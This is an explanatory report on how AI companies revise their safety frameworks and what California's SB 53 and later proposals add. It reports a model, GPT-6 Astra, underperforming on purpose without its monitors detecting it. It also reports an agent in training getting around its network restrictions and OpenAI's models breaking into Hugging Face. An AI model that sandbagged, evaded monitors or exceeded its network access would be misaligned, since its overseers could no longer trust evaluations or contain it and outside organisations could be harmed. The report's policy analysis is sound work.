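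A framework usually leaves the decisive judgment to the company. To judge whether OpenAI kept its promise on GPT-5.3-Codex, an outsider would need to know what "long-range autonomy" meant when OpenAI wrote the rule, and how the model did on tests that OpenAI calls proxies. For Astra, they would need to know which workloads continued in August and under what controls.

Even basic facts about staffing can be hard to check. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

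Companies may also find it harder to assess their own models as those models improve. In tests that pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI has mostly seen such evasion when it told the model to try, and it judged Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor. Still, if a model hid an ability, its developer could sincerely believe that no safeguard was required.

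Outside access helps, but testing a model does not show whether the company followed its rules. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations of the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

Outsiders can partly check whether a company followed its framework when it publishes both a precise rule and a record of what happened. In August, OpenAI said that when its monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 20 September, an AI agent in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but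 OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞. If the alert was of the most urgent kind, OpenAI exceeded its 30-minute limit by about two hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

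## Do the promises hold when companies can rewrite them, and does the law change that?

Companies write their own frameworks and can rewrite them. They often have good reason to. Most of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI began rewriting in August 2026 dated from 2023, according to Axios. But a company can also loosen a promise just before it becomes hard to keep.

### Small changes in wording

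Some of the changes are only a few words long.

| Company and subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, threshold for automated AI research | A speed-up of "e.g. 2x" past rates | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| xAI, what it does in response to danger | "would" | "may" |
| OpenAI, April 2025, safeguards when rivals have none | No competitor clause | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |
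| Anthropic, May 2025, people its security need not stop | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | All sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders |

Google DeepMind's "2x" was only an example, but it gave outsiders a way to judge whether a model had reached the threshold: they could check whether it had doubled the pace of research. With "substantially", Google DeepMind decides what counts as reaching it. xAI's change matters more, because a company that says it "may" shut down a system can do nothing and still keep its word.

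OpenAI's competitor clause applies if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman found that the same revision made the framework better organised and clearer about the risks of using a misaligned model inside the company. But he thought it wasn't "much of a commitment" because the framework did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

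Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first applied its third level of safeguards to a model, Claude Opus 4. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it argues that the biological threats at that level involve large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to ignore its restrictions) than through theft by an employee. The argument is reasonable, but an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic corrected a mistake in the standard or lowered it to match the security it had.

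Anthropic logged the change, but AI companies have also changed their safety policies without announcing it. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, keeps a record of these unannounced changes. Without such a record, someone reading a framework today would not know what the company used to promise.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

The largest revision so far took effect on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its whole policy with version 3.0. Anthropic had called the old policy "a public commitment" to have adequate safeguards in place before it trained or released any model that could cause a catastrophe, but the new version drops that language.

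The promise had been weakening for some time. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analysed the update for GovAI, traced changes to its competitor clause. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. After that, all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, but many people still thought the commitment to pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

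Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic will keep at least its current protections against chemical and biological misuse. Stronger security is now only a recommendation for the industry. This includes RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

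Anthropic still promises to delay a model in some situations that involve "highly capable" models and depend on its rivals. It currently defines "highly capable" as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
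| Every rival that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| A close rival cannot make that argument | No promise to delay |

Anthropic says the last situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It is also the situation in which a company would lose the most by keeping a promise to pause.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

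Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on every developer. If one company pauses development to build safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful company sets the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, doubts that governments will solve this problem soon, and GovAI quotes him as saying that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". He also argues that the current protections took great effort to build, and that the highest RAND standard, Level 5, is not yet possible.

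The other argument is that a company will be tempted not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so means paying for very costly safeguards or even stopping work. This is a serious concern for every framework whose thresholds trigger expensive measures, so outsiders should be wary when a company reports that its newest model falls just short of one.

OpenAI's handling of Astra six months later is some evidence against both arguments, because OpenAI declared a possible Critical rating despite the drawbacks and still released the model. But a pause of a few weeks is much easier to accept than the open-ended one Anthropic had in mind, so OpenAI's example does not settle the question.

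Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* said Anthropic's retreat "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz said Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they could retreat too.

Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first. They argued that a company that broke a pause commitment would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, but one that reports an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead would not. They worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to promise less. They also thought that a company so convinced that only collective action would work should push harder for regulation.

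They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which they thought unlikely. It could have kept the promise and later used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else, which they preferred. This is a fair defence of version 3.0, but it works only if the earlier promise was worth less than many people thought.

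### What Anthropic offered instead

Anthropic added two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, such as keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development work. Anthropic will report on whether it meets these goals, but says they are "not hard commitments".

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a more substantial document, the Risk Report, which assesses all its public models and any internal model that it decides poses significant extra risk. Each report must estimate the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

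Anthropic largely checks its own work. It must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions, and Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met. The terms of such a review are better than in most frameworks, because the reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish criticism freely, apart from confidential details.

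The reports have appeared roughly on schedule so far. Anthropic published the first in February 2026 and another in August, about as late as a six-month limit allows. The next is due by February 2027.

The early results are encouraging. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on automated research and published its findings in May. It also published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report roughly as the update anticipated. METR reviewed only one section, but few frameworks commit companies to this kind of outside scrutiny.

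Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind after the August one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that Anthropic was volunteering a great deal it could have kept private, "some of it rather alarming". He added the condition that Anthropic was not leaving out the worst of it, and readers cannot check whether that is true.

Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. Version 3.1 states that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, which any company is free to do. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review, so that decision no longer rests only with management. The latest version appears to be Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July.

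### What California's law adds

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

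SB 53 gives the promises new legal force, but the company still decides most of what to promise. Its framework must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the internal use of models. The law does not specify where a threshold should be, which safeguards are good enough, or when a company must stop.

A company can also still rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. This rule should end large unannounced changes at the companies it covers, though they can weaken a promise if they explain why. Anthropic's version 3.0 came with a lengthy explanation, so a revision like it could probably meet this requirement.

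Fines for breaking a framework also give companies a reason to promise less in the legally enforceable document. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework similarly, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If only the compliance documents count as frameworks under SB 53, a company could break the more ambitious promises in its voluntary policy without breaking the law. It still could not make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, although SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and in good faith.

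Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these fines, and he appears to have brought no public case by early December 2026. The maximum fine is also small, at $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Legislators cut it from $10 million before passing the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

The best defence of SB 53 is that legislators meant it to produce evidence. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, Scott Singer and colleagues argue that governments can entrench bad rules by acting too early and leave people unprotected by waiting. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives officials ways to check it. The report calls this a "critical first step" and says more should follow. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino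 Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic.

New York and Illinois have taken similar approaches. New York's RAISE Act sets rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois's SB 315 covers the same subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's code of practice is more specific about what a framework should contain. It calls for measurable tiers of risk, and Google DeepMind's phrase "substantially accelerating" would be hard to defend as measurable. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but it spells out duties that the EU's AI Act makes binding.

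### Why the law missed the Hugging Face intrusion

A law designed to gather evidence should at least ensure that the government learns when something goes badly wrong. But when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The public found out because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

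SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Two of the four kinds involve death or bodily injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. Another involves harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A model that breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone or causing enormous losses would not normally fit any of the four.

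The remaining kind comes closest. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. But a model can get past network controls without deceiving anyone, and the increase in catastrophic risk would be hard to prove.

The gap was partly deliberate. Late amendments narrowed the definitions of some kinds of incident to cases that cause actual harm. They also made companies' assessments of internal models confidential, so the state receives summaries every three months but the public cannot see them. Anthropic therefore publishes more about its internal models in its Risk Reports than the law requires.

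In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. The change would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

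Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, saw a possible commercial motive in OpenAI's request for more regulation. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that expensive rules could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. His concern would matter most if California extended the rules to smaller companies, since SB 53's framework rules exempt companies with revenue below $500 million.

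### Rules that companies could not rewrite

On 18 November, California published recommendations that go much further than OpenAI's request. The state would set baseline safety standards itself and require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release. Officials could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also describes two recently signed laws that would help supply the testers by setting up a system for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors.

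In December, Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, and State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill aimed at the five fastest-moving AI companies. It would limit the share of computing power they can use for recursive self-improvement, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter. The companies would also have to submit monthly safety reports for independent verification, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

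On 7 December, California lawmakers announced a package of bills that included safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). If California passed rules like these, a company could no longer avoid a limit by revising its own framework. For now they are only proposals, and companies covered by SB 53 can still lower their own safety thresholds if they publish a justification.
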